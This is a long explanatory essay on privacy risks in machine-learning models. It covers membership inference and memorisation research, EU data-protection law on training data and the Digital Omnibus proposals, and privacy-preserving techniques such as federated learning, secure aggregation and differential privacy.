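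The effect of model size is less clear. Nasr and colleagues had nine open models generate a billion tokens each, and within each family the larger models produced more distinct memorised passages. The seven-billion-parameter RedPajama model produced about 2.9 million, and the three-billion version produced 1.6 million. Hayes and colleagues found no such steady rise for membership inference when the training data grew along with the model. They also found no correlation between a text's exposure to extraction and its exposure to membership inference, so a developer who has tested for only one knows little about the other.

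### The case that researchers overstate the danger

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) makes the fullest sceptical argument. Readers can look people up directly in a published dataset, but with a published model they must first carry out an attack. The paper argues that most such attacks work less well in the real world than the literature suggests.

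Domingo-Ferrer says that membership inference gives a definite answer only if the training data meet two conditions, exhaustivity and non-diversity. In his example, Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in the data. She knows his age, job and postcode, and she learns from an attack that the data included a record with these details. Unless the data cover the whole population (exhaustivity), the record could belong to someone else with the same details, and Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If they do cover the whole population, everybody was in the data and Alice has learned nothing. She could still discover his income, but only if all the matching records show a similar income (non-diversity). Most training sets are samples with varied contents, so they fail both conditions, and a developer can make sure of this by leaving some people out.

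He accepts one important exception: data in which everyone has the same illness, like the records of the HIV clinic.

He argues that reconstructing a table by membership inference takes a great deal of computation, because an attacker has to test every possible combination of values. With 100 ages, two sexes, 1,000 diagnoses and 365 admission dates, that means 73 million tests, and the best attacks also require additional models. For free text, he argues, finding a passage that contains 64 bits or more of information by trial is as hopeless as guessing a cryptographic key. Even an attacker who produces a plausible passage cannot tell whether it is real without the training data. Attacks that reveal general properties of a dataset, such as whether most of its photographs show white men, rarely disclose anything about an individual. He concludes that defences which greatly reduce a model's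 accuracy may often be unnecessary.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, reviewed representative membership inference attacks and found them a weak threat under realistic conditions. No attack in the review met all four conditions that Domingo-Ferrer lists: the target model is not overfitted, it performs its task well, the attack is reliable, and its cost is reasonable. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA was much less precise against well-trained models when few of the candidates had been in the training data, and that the records it identified as most vulnerable changed from run to run. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that attacks often flag records the model never saw because they closely resemble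 a training record.

These points apply strongly when an attacker wants to learn about an ordinary person in a large, varied dataset, but less strongly in three other situations.

First, Domingo-Ferrer asks whether an inference is "unequivocal", which is a far higher bar than the legal test of whether the likelihood of identification is insignificant. An insurer that is 96 per cent sure about a customer can raise that customer's premium without ruling out every other explanation.

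Leaving people out of the sample also protects Neil only if somebody else matches what Alice knows about him. The woman of 71 who fell on a ferry on 3 March is probably the only person in the country who fits that description, whether or not the hospital's training data include everyone. The more an attacker knows about someone, the fewer other people fit the description.

The comparison with a cryptographic key fails for text that a model has memorised, because the model is far more likely to produce that text than a random guess is. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, and will appear about once in 200 attempts, even if it looks random. GPT-2 reproduced 128-bit random identifiers that nobody could have found by guessing, including one that occurred in only one training document.

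Domingo-Ferrer's claim that attackers can't tell real data from invented data is better supported. Nasr and colleagues searched the web by hand for 494 outputs of the attacked chatbot and found 150 of them, so an attacker with no way to check would have been wrong to trust a typical output. But some outputs, like the former partner's address, are easy to check.

### Whether an outsider can prove that a model trained on given data

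Even an accurate membership inference attack may fail as evidence that a model was trained on someone's data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) considers a person who tries to convince a judge of this by showing that a company's model assigns their text an unusually high probability. The person must also show how often a model not trained on the text would do the same. Nobody outside the company can find this out, because they would have to train the same model again without the text, and the company keeps its data and methods secret.

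The usual substitute is to compare the text with others that appeared after the model's training cutoff and so cannot have been in its training data. Zhang and colleagues object that newer texts differ in other ways, such as the events they mention. A text can also influence the model through other people's writing about it. In their example, a developer removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from the training data, but the model still assigns the real opening a higher probability than a version with a different hero's name, because it was trained on reviews and encyclopaedia entries about Harry Potter. Similarly, a model that was not trained on the discharge letter about the ferry accident could have learned the story from a newspaper.

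Banaei and colleagues found that inserting scientific papers into the training data also raised the log-probability of papers they had not inserted, by 0.0421 per token. The inserted papers gained only a further 0.0232. Without matched outside papers, someone comparing the models with and without the insertions could have mistaken a model's familiarity with the field for training on a particular paper.

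Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof that a model was trained on particular data. For the first, the hospital could choose one of 1,000 possible codes at random, hide it in a letter before anyone can copy the letter, and later rank all 1,000 codes by the probability the model assigns them. If the model was not trained on the letter, its ranking is independent of the random choice, so the real code has at most a 1 per cent chance of ranking in the top ten. The second is to mark a text with a subtle statistical pattern that a model picks up in training. The third is to extract a long, distinctive passage from the model, which needs no preparation by the person whose data it is.

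Some researchers have tried to make membership inference more reliable by giving guarantees for a set of records. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) selects likely training records from a list while limiting the proportion of mistakes among them, and *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) aims for the same kind of control. The first method calibrates its scores on records known to be outside the training data, such as records newer than the model, so its guarantee depends on the assumption that Zhang and colleagues dispute. When Banaei and colleagues applied this kind of error control to single documents in their own favourable setting, the main score identified no training documents with confidence, even when half of the candidates were training documents. The refined score identified 54 of 4,832.

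Zhang and colleagues are therefore right about tests run by outsiders. Their objection is much weaker for a developer's own tests, because the developer knows the training set and can hold back a random part of it for comparison. The French procedure and the EDPB's opinion both put the burden of testing on the party that can do it properly. A patient who only suspects that their data was used is in the weak position that Veale, Binns and Edwards predicted in 2018.

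### Small predictive, fine-tuned and general models

The first membership inference experiments included a model like the hospital's. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, some of them on hospital discharge records, then queried them and found that such models can be vulnerable. A discharge predictor can mainly reveal that a person's record was in the training data. Later evidence suggests that if the developer has avoided overfitting, the risk is low for an ordinary patient, but unusual patients may still be exposed.

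A small test with no hits does not rule out exposure of other records. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) gives the arithmetic for an attack that produces no false positives. If the attack would flag a share q of the training records, the chance that it flags none of N randomly chosen ones is (1 − q)ᴺ, which falls to 5 per cent when q is about 3/N. Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 of its 50,000 patients and gets no hits. Up to 0.3 per cent of the patients, or 150 people, could still be exposed. If the attack detects only half of the exposed records, that number rises to 300. The hospital can learn what share the attack detects only by testing it on known leaks, for example by planting artificial records.

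Fine-tuned language models give the most cause for concern. A model that the hospital has adapted to its discharge letters can produce text, and it was trained on a small set of letters, perhaps several times over, in which the same histories recur. Domingo-Ferrer himself cites an experiment in which membership inference barely beat guessing on language models' original training data but worked far better on fine-tuning data. The direct evidence from medicine is thinner. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) points out that earlier tests mostly assumed the attacker already had the beginning of a patient's note and looked for an exact continuation. Such tests overstate the danger from strangers, miss a diagnosis that the model gives in other words, and can count standard phrases as leaks. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025)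 proposes tests for individual patients that use only prompts and separate a memorised history from a typical one. Until a hospital has run such tests, with letters held back for comparison, it has no good reason to treat its fine-tuned model as anonymous.

A large general model is unlikely to reveal the details of a private individual whom a single web page mentions once, and an outsider could hardly show that the page was in the training data. People whose details appear on many pages, or many times on one page, are more exposed. But even low rates of memorisation add up across a whole training set. Nasr and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had memorised hundreds of millions of 50-token passages, about a gigabyte of text, and their sample contained the personal details of dozens of people. The developer of such a model cannot credibly claim that no one's data can be recovered, and cannot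 say in advance whose data can be.

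## Which personal data may be used for training

Everyone, including Hamburg's data protection authority, accepts that a training set can contain personal data. A developer therefore needs a legal ground for collecting and training on that data, whatever the legal status of the finished model. The disagreement is over which ground is sufficient and how much data it covers.

For material from the web, the most detailed guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft of 7 July that was open for comments until 30 October. The draft covers private companies that use automated tools to collect text, images or recordings from other people's websites, or that train on a collection someone else has scraped. It does not cover public bodies, or companies that train on data they already hold. The scraper and a developer who reuses the collection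 are normally each responsible for their own processing, so the developer cannot rely on the scraper's legal ground.

### Why consent drops out

The EDPB thinks developers most probably cannot rely on consent to scrape personal data. A developer has no relationship with the people on the pages and usually cannot tell who they all are, so it cannot ask them. Some of them do not even know that their data are online. People who publish something do not thereby consent to its use in training. The absence of a robots.txt file, in which a website's owner tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone, does not amount to consent from the people the site mentions either.

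The other grounds fit even less well, since a scraper has no contract with these people and a private company rarely has a public task. That leaves legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), which most private developers already rely on. It applies only if there is a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

### The interest and the need for the data

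An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples for AI are developing a conversational assistant, developing a system that detects fraud, and improving the detection of threats to an information system. If the developer of a general-purpose model does not yet know what people will use it for, the EDPB recommends describing the objective, such as whether it is commercial, public or scientific. Almost any developer can do this, so few will fail the first condition. A vague interest also weakens the second condition, because it is hard to show that any data are unnecessary for a goal nobody has defined.

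Necessity has two parts. The processing must actually serve the interest, and there must be no equally effective way that intrudes less.

One sentence barely changes a model, as the toy example about Mia Müller showed, so hardly any individual's data would be necessary when considered alone. But a developer who left everybody out for this reason would have no model. The EDPB therefore looks at the criteria for collecting data rather than at each individual. It accepts that the principle of data minimisation does not forbid training on large volumes of data, but it expects a developer to narrow its criteria before it starts and thinks this may decide whether the developer meets the condition.

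The draft gives examples of narrowing. Before collection, the developer should consider synthetic data, list the kinds of data it expects to find, and filter out kinds it does not need, such as bank transactions and locations. It should skip sites used mainly by children and sites that use robots.txt or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated visitors) to clearly oppose scraping. During and after collection, it should remove data with a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers, and where feasible anonymise or pseudonymise the rest.

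These filters can find a telephone number by its pattern, but they may miss the sentence about the woman on the ferry, which has no such pattern and would identify her even without her name. Synthetic text has a different weakness. It usually comes from a model that learned from human writing, so the question of whether using personal data was necessary applies to that earlier model.

The main question is therefore what "equally effective" means. If a developer may define effectiveness as the best general model it can build, almost no smaller or cleaner collection will count as an alternative. The EDPB does not say how much quality a developer must give up. A developer who had compared a filtered collection with an unfiltered one, and could show how much quality the filtering lost, would have a much better case than one who only asserted that more data are better.

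### The balance

The third condition weighs the developer's interest against everyone else's. The EDPB considers people's interest in controlling their own data, the risk to free expression if they censor themselves because they feel watched, and the risk of deepfakes, which are convincing fake pictures, recordings or videos of real people. Data about children and private details such as location and finances weigh more heavily. Scraping also weighs more heavily when it covers more sites and material going back many years, because it interferes more with people's privacy. The EDPB also notes that a developer cannot easily delete personal data from a model after training it.

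What a model memorises therefore matters when weighing the developer's interests against those of the people whose data it used, as well as in the dispute over whether the weights contain personal data. The EDPB lists removing duplicates among the measures that can tip the balance towards the developer. In tests by Banaei and colleagues, papers that appeared several times in a model's training data were much easier to detect, which supports this measure.

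Whether personal data may be used for training depends heavily on what people can reasonably expect. The EDPB accepts that many people now know that others may collect and reuse what they put online, but not that they expect this for every purpose, company and kind of data. In its examples, someone who uploads data to an open platform that permits scraping and warns its users about it can expect developers to use the data, unlike someone who uploads data to a platform that blocks scrapers and forbids AI training.

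Both examples concern people who uploaded their own data, but the woman on the ferry may appear online because a newspaper reported the accident, and her sister because a relative mentioned her epilepsy in a post. Neither chose the site or read its warnings. The site owner decides whether to add a robots.txt file, so its absence is very weak evidence of what the two women expected. If the file is there, it still protects them, since the EDPB wants developers to skip such sites.

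A developer who would otherwise lose the balance can add safeguards, but the EDPB does not give credit for measures that the law already requires. The line is hard to draw, because the draft treats the exclusion of certain sources both as part of data minimisation and as a safeguard. Two examples mark the ends of the range. A company that collects large numbers of voice recordings to build a voice generator, and does nothing to protect them or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. A company that builds a text model may generally pass if it does all of the following:

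- uses only freely accessible text that the people concerned have manifestly made public themselves, and leaves out material whose copyright holders object;
- limits memorisation and problematic outputs;
- helps people to exercise their rights;
- publishes its sources.

That second example permits less than it appears to, because most of what the web contains about private people was published by someone else, such as a journalist, a club secretary or a former spouse. A developer who collected only what people had published about themselves would have much less data than was used to train today's large models. The EDPB leaves the wide range between its two examples to be assessed case by case.

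Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to processing based on legitimate interest if they give reasons that relate to their own situation. The controller must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. For training, the timing of an objection matters more than the reasons, because a developer can drop one person's data before training with almost no effect on the model, but afterwards may have to retrain or rely on a filter. The EDPB therefore suggests that developers go further than Article 21 by letting people object before collection without having to give reasons, and by keeping an opt-out list.

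An opt-out helps only people who know about it. The EDPB accepts that a developer who collects 20 years of forum posts without direct identifiers may publish a notice on its own website, because informing each person would take disproportionate effort. But it expects a developer who collects the recent posts of a closed group of 5,000 named people, with their email addresses, to write to each of them. So the people in the largest collections, who are least likely to know about the scraping, will normally get only a notice on a site they have no reason to visit.

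### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

For special categories of data, the developer also needs an exception under Article 9. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but not what others write about them. In a 2023 judgment on Facebook, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one block and cannot separate them at the time of collection, Article 9's prohibition applies to the whole block if it contains even one sensitive item that no exception covers. A large crawl of the web will always contain such an item, so on a literal reading, nearly every large language model began with unlawful processing.

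In *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment on Google's search engine, the Court held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data binds a search engine, but only within the framework of its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, this means the prohibition applies after a person asks the search engine to remove a link. The EDPB thinks the same reasoning can apply to training if four conditions hold. The processing must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways. It must involve sensitive data only incidentally, because some remain despite efforts to avoid them. The developer must be unable, or hardly able, to tell in advance whether the data include any sensitive data. The developer must also take measures against the spread of sensitive data.

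The developer has to filter data before collecting them, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds them or a person plausibly points them out, and test the model's resistance to data extraction. Once the model is in use, the developer must monitor its outputs and block any sensitive data that appear.

The first condition is the weakest part. A search engine links to pages that others have published and can quickly remove a link, whereas a developer copies the pages, trains on them, and cannot remove one person's diagnosis as easily. The EDPB does not explain which similarities are relevant, so the ICO's warning about relying on search-engine rulings still stands. privacyworld.blog's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) makes a wider criticism: the EDPB admits that a controller may not know what it has collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it, but does not always adjust its requirements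 to match. For special categories of data, the EDPB does adjust them by tying the duty to what the developer can do, but it relies on a judgment about search engines to do so.

### Meta in Cologne and OpenAI in Rome

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the three conditions to Meta's plan to train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia had asked for an injunction, and the court had to decide quickly because training was due to start within days. It refused the injunction on 23 May.

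The court accepted training as a legitimate purpose. It found the processing necessary because training needs large amounts of data, which nobody can anonymise completely and reliably, so Meta had no equally effective but less intrusive option. In balancing the interests involved, the court recognised that the posts could include sensitive data and information about children and other third parties. But Meta was using only public posts, which search engines could find anyway, and was leaving out identifiers such as names and email addresses. Meta had also announced its plans in 2024, and users could make their posts private or object.

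The ruling is good authority that legitimate interest can support training, but its scope is limited. The court made only a preliminary, summary assessment, as is usual in urgent proceedings. Unlike a scraper, Meta could also inform its users directly and receive their objections. An announcement in 2024 cannot have shaped what someone expected when posting a photograph in 2012, so for older posts the ruling depends heavily on the chance to opt out. That chance is less useful to people who appear in somebody else's post and cannot make it private.

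For sensitive data in such posts, the court also relied on the search-engine judgment and took the view that the prohibition takes effect only after the person concerned makes a request. Under the EDPB's much stricter draft, from a year later, developers are expected to carry out filtering, deletion and testing whether or not anybody complains. The draft covers only scraping from outside sources, so it would not have governed Meta's plan directly. But a court that now followed the EDPB's reading of *GC and Others* would have to examine Meta's filters much more closely.

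In December 2024 Italy's supervisory authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI 15 million euros over ChatGPT. It found that OpenAI had trained on personal data without first identifying a legal ground and had not properly informed people. It also objected to an unreported data breach and a lack of age checks. OpenAI challenged the decision before the Court of Rome, which suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it in March 2026.

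Neither the fine nor its annulment shows whether scraping for ChatGPT could have met the three conditions. The Garante penalised OpenAI for not choosing a legal ground beforehand. It passed questions about continuing infringements to the Irish authority because OpenAI had since set up its European headquarters in Ireland. In practice, a developer has to carry out the assessment before it collects the data, and keep a record of it.

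### Article 88c disappears and returns

With so little case law, the European Commission tried to settle the matter in the GDPR itself. Article 88c of its Digital Omnibus of November 2025 confirmed that controllers may, where appropriate, rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The Commission kept the balancing test and added an unconditional right to object, with no need to give reasons. A recital in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the April version of the negotiating text, lists factors to weigh in the balancing test, including benefits to society (such as removing bias) and respect for technical signals by which a service limits the use of its data for AI.

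The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion on the package on 11 February 2026. They saw no need for a special article, since regulators had already accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal ground for AI. They were more open to a separate exception for residual sensitive data, if it had clear limits.

In April the Council's Presidency, then held by Cyprus, dropped Article 88c. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note to the member states, gives the reasons. The article would add no legal certainty, because the data protection authorities had already confirmed the point. Several member states also thought that a rule about one technology did not belong in a law that covers all technologies, and that singling out one legal ground would suggest it ranks above the others. An unconditional right to object might also be hard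 to implement in a trained model.

The Council of the EU hoped to agree its position in June, after working through five compromise texts. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from a Czech trade association, reports that Germany and seven other states asked for more time and the item was taken off the agenda. Ireland took over the Council Presidency in July. By September, according to noyb's *KI* (2026), a leaked Irish paper proposed giving priority to AI companies' interests. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), the privacy activist Max Schrems warned that everything people had ever typed into a digital system would become "fair game" for AI companies.

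On 21 October the member states agreed their mandate, Council document ST 14756/26 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). It restored the article as Article 88 bis, alongside Article 25a on pseudonymised data. According to KIberblick, the article allows controllers to process personal data to develop and operate an AI system or model on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). Safeguards and the ordinary right to object under Article 21 apply whichever legal ground the controller uses.

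Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, but their votes are not evidence that they opposed Article 88 bis. Rudl and KIberblick report that Germany complained mainly about trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

The European Parliament's position is not due until February 2027. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a June draft from two parliamentary committees that largely preserves people's existing rights under the GDPR. Until Parliament and the Council agree, developers have to work with the current GDPR and the EDPB's guidance.

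### Whether Article 88 bis changes the law

The argument for the article is that developers already rely on legitimate interest, although whether they may do so remains open to dispute. A clear sentence in the GDPR would spare them from defending that legal basis in every country. It would help small companies that cannot afford years of litigation more than it would help Meta.

Schrems's campaign group, noyb, argues the opposite in *AI* (2026). It says processing "in the context of AI" would become lawful more or less automatically, because the law would presume that the company's interest prevails. The permission would cover data about people who have never been customers of an AI company, including chats and posts they wrote decades ago. noyb adds that the new references to safeguards and Article 21 give people no extra protection, since those duties already apply. It also expects American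 companies to gain most, because few European ones have as much data or capital.

If KIberblick's account of the article is right, the claim about automatic lawfulness goes too far, because a rule that refers to Article 6(1)(f) also applies that provision's conditions, including necessity and balancing. A company that scraped voice recordings without any safeguards would then still fail to meet them.

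noyb is on firmer ground about the safeguards. For training based on legitimate interest, Article 21 already applies, and the unconditional right to object in the Commission's version has gone. The extension to other legal grounds would be new, but it does little for someone whose data a company has scraped, because scrapers rarely use another ground. The member states that worried in April about carrying out an unconditional objection have had their way, while their other two objections, about a rule for one technology and a favoured legal ground, apply to Article 88 bis just as much.

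If the article only restates existing law, as its defenders say, it is also hard to see why the Council restored it six months after calling it superfluous. Judges tend to assume that legislators add provisions for a reason, and a company's lawyers would argue that this one was meant to tilt the balancing test in the company's favour. The most likely effect is therefore a modest shift in close cases. noyb's fear would come true only if courts treated the mention of AI as a substitute for the balancing test, and a sentence in the final text stating that the test applies in full would remove most of that risk.

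### The exception for residual sensitive data

The mandate's rule on special categories would change more. The Council kept it when it dropped Article 88c in April, and KIberblick's account of the October version describes the same core rule. Sensitive data may be in the training material only as an incidental residue. A company must not collect them deliberately and must delete any it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, it must keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The Council's April text gives the details, which can be compared with what the EDPB's draft expects under current law.

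| Where the data are | EDPB's draft, under present law | Omnibus exception, April text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filter before collection; delete at once what slips through | Take effective measures to avoid sensitive data; delete what turns up |
| Model | Test against extraction; consider unlearning in the longer term | Delete, unless this is impossible or takes manifestly disproportionate effort, for example because the developer would have to re-engineer the model |
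| Outputs | Filter, monitor constantly and block at once | Keep data that cannot be deleted out of outputs and away from third parties |

The exception would help a developer that accidentally scraped a patients' forum while collecting general text. It doesn't cover sensitive data that users type into a deployed system, or sensitive data that the developer needs. A hospital that fine-tunes a language model on its discharge letters needs the diagnoses, so it must rely on another exception in Article 9, such as consent or a law on medical research.

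The main argument for the written exception is that the alternatives are worse. Without it, developers face a literal prohibition that nobody enforces against large models, or must rely on a doubtful comparison with a search engine. The exception would bind the developer at all three points and require it to show that its measures work. The April text also refers to sensitive data "memorised in the AI system or AI model". A law based on the premise that models can memorise such data would leave little room for the Hamburg data protection authority's earlier view that weights cannot hold personal data.

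noyb directs its criticism at Article 88 bis and not at this exception, but the two provisions work together. One offers a legal ground for collecting almost anything, and the other removes the main obstacle when the collection includes illness, religion or sexuality. The exception is open to an objection of its own. Effort is disproportionate in relation to something, and the more a company has spent on a model, the more easily it can claim that rebuilding it for one person would be excessive. The developer would then benefit from having trained first and searched afterwards. Regulators could counter this by judging the effort from the moment when the developer should have looked, before training, when deletion was cheap.

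The third-party condition may be the strictest. Suppose a general model has memorised the sentence about the woman's depression from a forum, and the developer cannot remove it. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can try to stop the sentence from appearing in answers. If it publishes the weights, it makes the sentence available to anyone who downloads them, with no filter. Read literally, the exception would then no longer protect the developer, who would have to remove the data before release or keep the weights private.

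## Whether privacy-preserving training meets the legal standard

Once a model has memorised a sentence about a patient, the developer may be unable to remove it and may have to keep the weights private. It would be better to prevent the memorisation during training. Most methods called privacy-preserving machine learning only hide data from the people who carry out the training. Differential privacy is the one that limits what the finished model reveals about the people in its training data. The EDPB has not said how strict that limit must be for a model to count as anonymous.

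### Federated learning

Suppose three hospitals want to train a discharge predictor together, but none will send its files to the others. In federated learning, a coordinator sends the current model to all three. Each hospital trains it on its own patients' records and returns only the changes to the weights, called an update. The coordinator averages the updates, usually counting larger hospitals more heavily, and sends out the improved model. After many rounds, the model has learned from all the patients without any file leaving its hospital.

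A model update can still reveal a patient's data. For example, a simple model might predict the length of a hospital stay by multiplying the patient's age and number of medicines by one weight each and adding a constant. In ordinary training, the adjustment to each weight is proportional to the prediction error times the number that weight multiplies, and the adjustment to the constant is proportional to the error alone. Suppose a hospital trains on one patient, who is 71 and takes four medicines, and the model overestimates her stay by two days. The three adjustments are in the proportion 142 to 8 to 2. Anyone who sees them can divide the first two by the third and get 71 and 4. The coordinator, which has the model and normally sets the size of the training steps, can also calculate the two-day error and subtract it from the predicted stay to learn the real one.

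Individual records are harder to recover from a model update computed from many patients' data, because the update combines their contributions. An attacker has to search for a set of records that would have produced the same update. The risk is greatest when each participant holds data on very few people. Domingo-Ferrer doubts that most attacks are dangerous but makes an exception for this case, because when a phone holds one person's health measurements, a general property of that data is a fact about that person.

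In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a guest post on the blog of the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the ICO tells organisations to assess whether an attacker could observe a single participant's update, follow the model's changes over time or manipulate the model. It adds that federated learning does not stop personal information from leaking through the output, so organisations that find such risks should combine it with other techniques. Zaman, Gauravaram and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT*, a survey of methods for connected devices, find that federated learning needs other mechanisms to give a formal guarantee. They warn that even encrypted updates can leak information through the pattern of network traffic.

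Keeping the files at the hospitals helps a controller with data minimisation and security, but the GDPR still applies to the training. If someone could work out an identifiable patient's details from a model update, the update is personal data for whoever could do so, and also for a coordinator that acts on the hospitals' instructions.

### Secure aggregation

With secure aggregation, the coordinator learns the total of the updates without seeing any individual update. Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. The masks are 20 for A and B, 11 for A and C, and 6 for B and C. One hospital in each pair adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it.

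- A sends 5 + 20 + 11 = 36.
- B sends 7 − 20 + 6 = −7.
- C sends 9 − 11 − 6 = −8.

When the coordinator adds the three messages, the masks cancel and leave 21, the sum of 5, 7 and 9. The coordinator cannot work out A's number from the 36, because different masks could have turned any number into 36. Real systems do this for every weight and draw the masks from a very large range. They also have a backup procedure for when a participant drops out, because its masks would otherwise remain in the total.

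The total stays visible. If A and B share their numbers, they can subtract their combined 12 from 21 and learn that C held 9. If only one hospital's patients have a certain illness, the total may reveal it even without collusion. The total also goes into the model, which can memorise a sentence whether or not anyone saw which hospital it came from.

### Encrypted computation and secure hardware

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. Whoever has the key can decrypt the result and get the answer the original numbers would have given. A hospital could send encrypted files to a cloud company, have the company train a model on them, and then decrypt the weights itself. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Secure aggregation is a simple case of it. Both techniques are far slower than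 ordinary calculation, which makes them hard to use for training large models.

The EDPB accepts that encryption can support anonymisation by limiting access, but points out that encryption is reversible by design. An assessor must therefore consider whether someone without the key could decrypt the data, for instance by breaking the cipher. A cloud company that works on the hospital's instructions holds personal data whatever the result of that assessment.

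Secure hardware achieves something similar with much less extra computation. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. The chip can produce a signed statement of which program is running, which a hospital can check before sending data. The hospital has to trust the manufacturer, however, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around such protection.

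All these techniques provide what the ICO calls input privacy. Once the hospital decrypts the weights or takes them out of the protected area, the model can reveal as much as if the hospital had trained it on an open machine.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise to the training, so that leaving out any one record would probably have produced much the same model. Let D be the hospital's training set, and D′ the same set without one patient's record. Because of the noise, each set can lead to many different models, some more probable than others. The training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of sets and every group S of possible models,

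Pr[the model from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the model from D′ is in S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged.

Apart from the small allowance δ, e^ε is the largest factor by which one record can change the probability of any result. When ε is 0, the factor is 1 and the record makes no difference. The factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and 7.4 when ε is 2.

The number δ allows for rare failures and must be tiny. A procedure that publishes each patient's record in full with a probability of 1 in 50,000, and otherwise reveals nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/50,000. But in a hospital with 50,000 patients, it exposes one of them on average. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper with applications to the US census, warns that people often misinterpret δ.

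Engineers usually apply differential privacy by changing the ordinary training step. That step calculates a gradient, which is the direction and distance by which to adjust the weights, for a whole batch of records together. In the private version, the program

1. draws a random batch of records;
2. calculates a separate gradient for each record;
3. clips each gradient, which means shrinking it to a fixed maximum length if it is longer;
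4. adds up the clipped gradients, together with random noise in proportion to the maximum length;
5. divides by the batch size and adjusts the weights.

The patient with the adjustments of 142, 8 and 2 has a gradient with a length of about 142. If the maximum length is 1, clipping turns the adjustments into roughly 0.998, 0.056 and 0.014. This limits how far her data can move the model, but dividing 0.998 by 0.014 still gives her age. If each number then receives random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the division no longer reveals her age, because the noise is usually much larger than 0.014. The general pattern survives because thousands of patients push the weights in similar directions, while the amount of noise stays the same however many patients are in the batch.

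The developer then calculates the total ε and δ used across all the steps. The resulting limit holds whatever an attacker knows and whatever methods researchers invent later. It also applies to any later use of the model, including every answer it gives. This is an advantage over attack tests, which show resistance only to the attacks tested. But the limit does not protect the training files, which the developer still holds, or the details that a doctor types into the finished system.

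| Technique | Training data | Trained model | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Files stay with their holders, but updates can reveal them | No protection | No protection |
| Secure aggregation | Hides each holder's update, but not the total | No protection | No protection |
| Encrypted computation | Hides the data from whoever does the calculation | Hides the weights only until someone decrypts them | Can hide queries and answers from the operator, but not what an answer reveals to its recipient |
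| Secure hardware | Hides the data from the machine's operator, unless the hardware has a flaw | Can hide the weights from the host | As for encrypted computation |
| Differential privacy in training | No protection | Limits what the weights reveal about any one record | The same limit covers every answer, but not the user's own query |

### What a given ε rules out

Suppose an insurer examines the finished model to decide whether a patient's record was in the training data. Let S be all the models that would lead it to say yes. If her record was in the data, the probability that the insurer says yes is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, that probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Putting the two rates into the definition gives

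TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent and with a negligible δ, no attack can correctly flag more than 0.27 per cent of the patients in the data when ε is 1, or 0.74 per cent when ε is 2. The LiRA attack reached 8.4 per cent at the same false-positive rate against an unprotected image classifier. When ε is 8, the factor e^ε is 2,981 and the formula allows more than 100 per cent, so it sets no limit. Exchanging D and D′ gives a second inequality, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ, but its limit at ε = 8 is still 99.97 per cent.

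The same factor limits how much the model can change the insurer's suspicion that the patient was in the data. The odds can rise to at most e^ε times their starting value.

| ε | Highest true-positive rate at a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate | A suspicion of 1 per cent can rise to | A suspicion of 50 per cent can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 per cent | 2.7 per cent | 73 per cent |
| 2 | 0.74 per cent | 6.9 per cent | 88 per cent |
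| 8 | 99.97 per cent | 97 per cent | 99.97 per cent |

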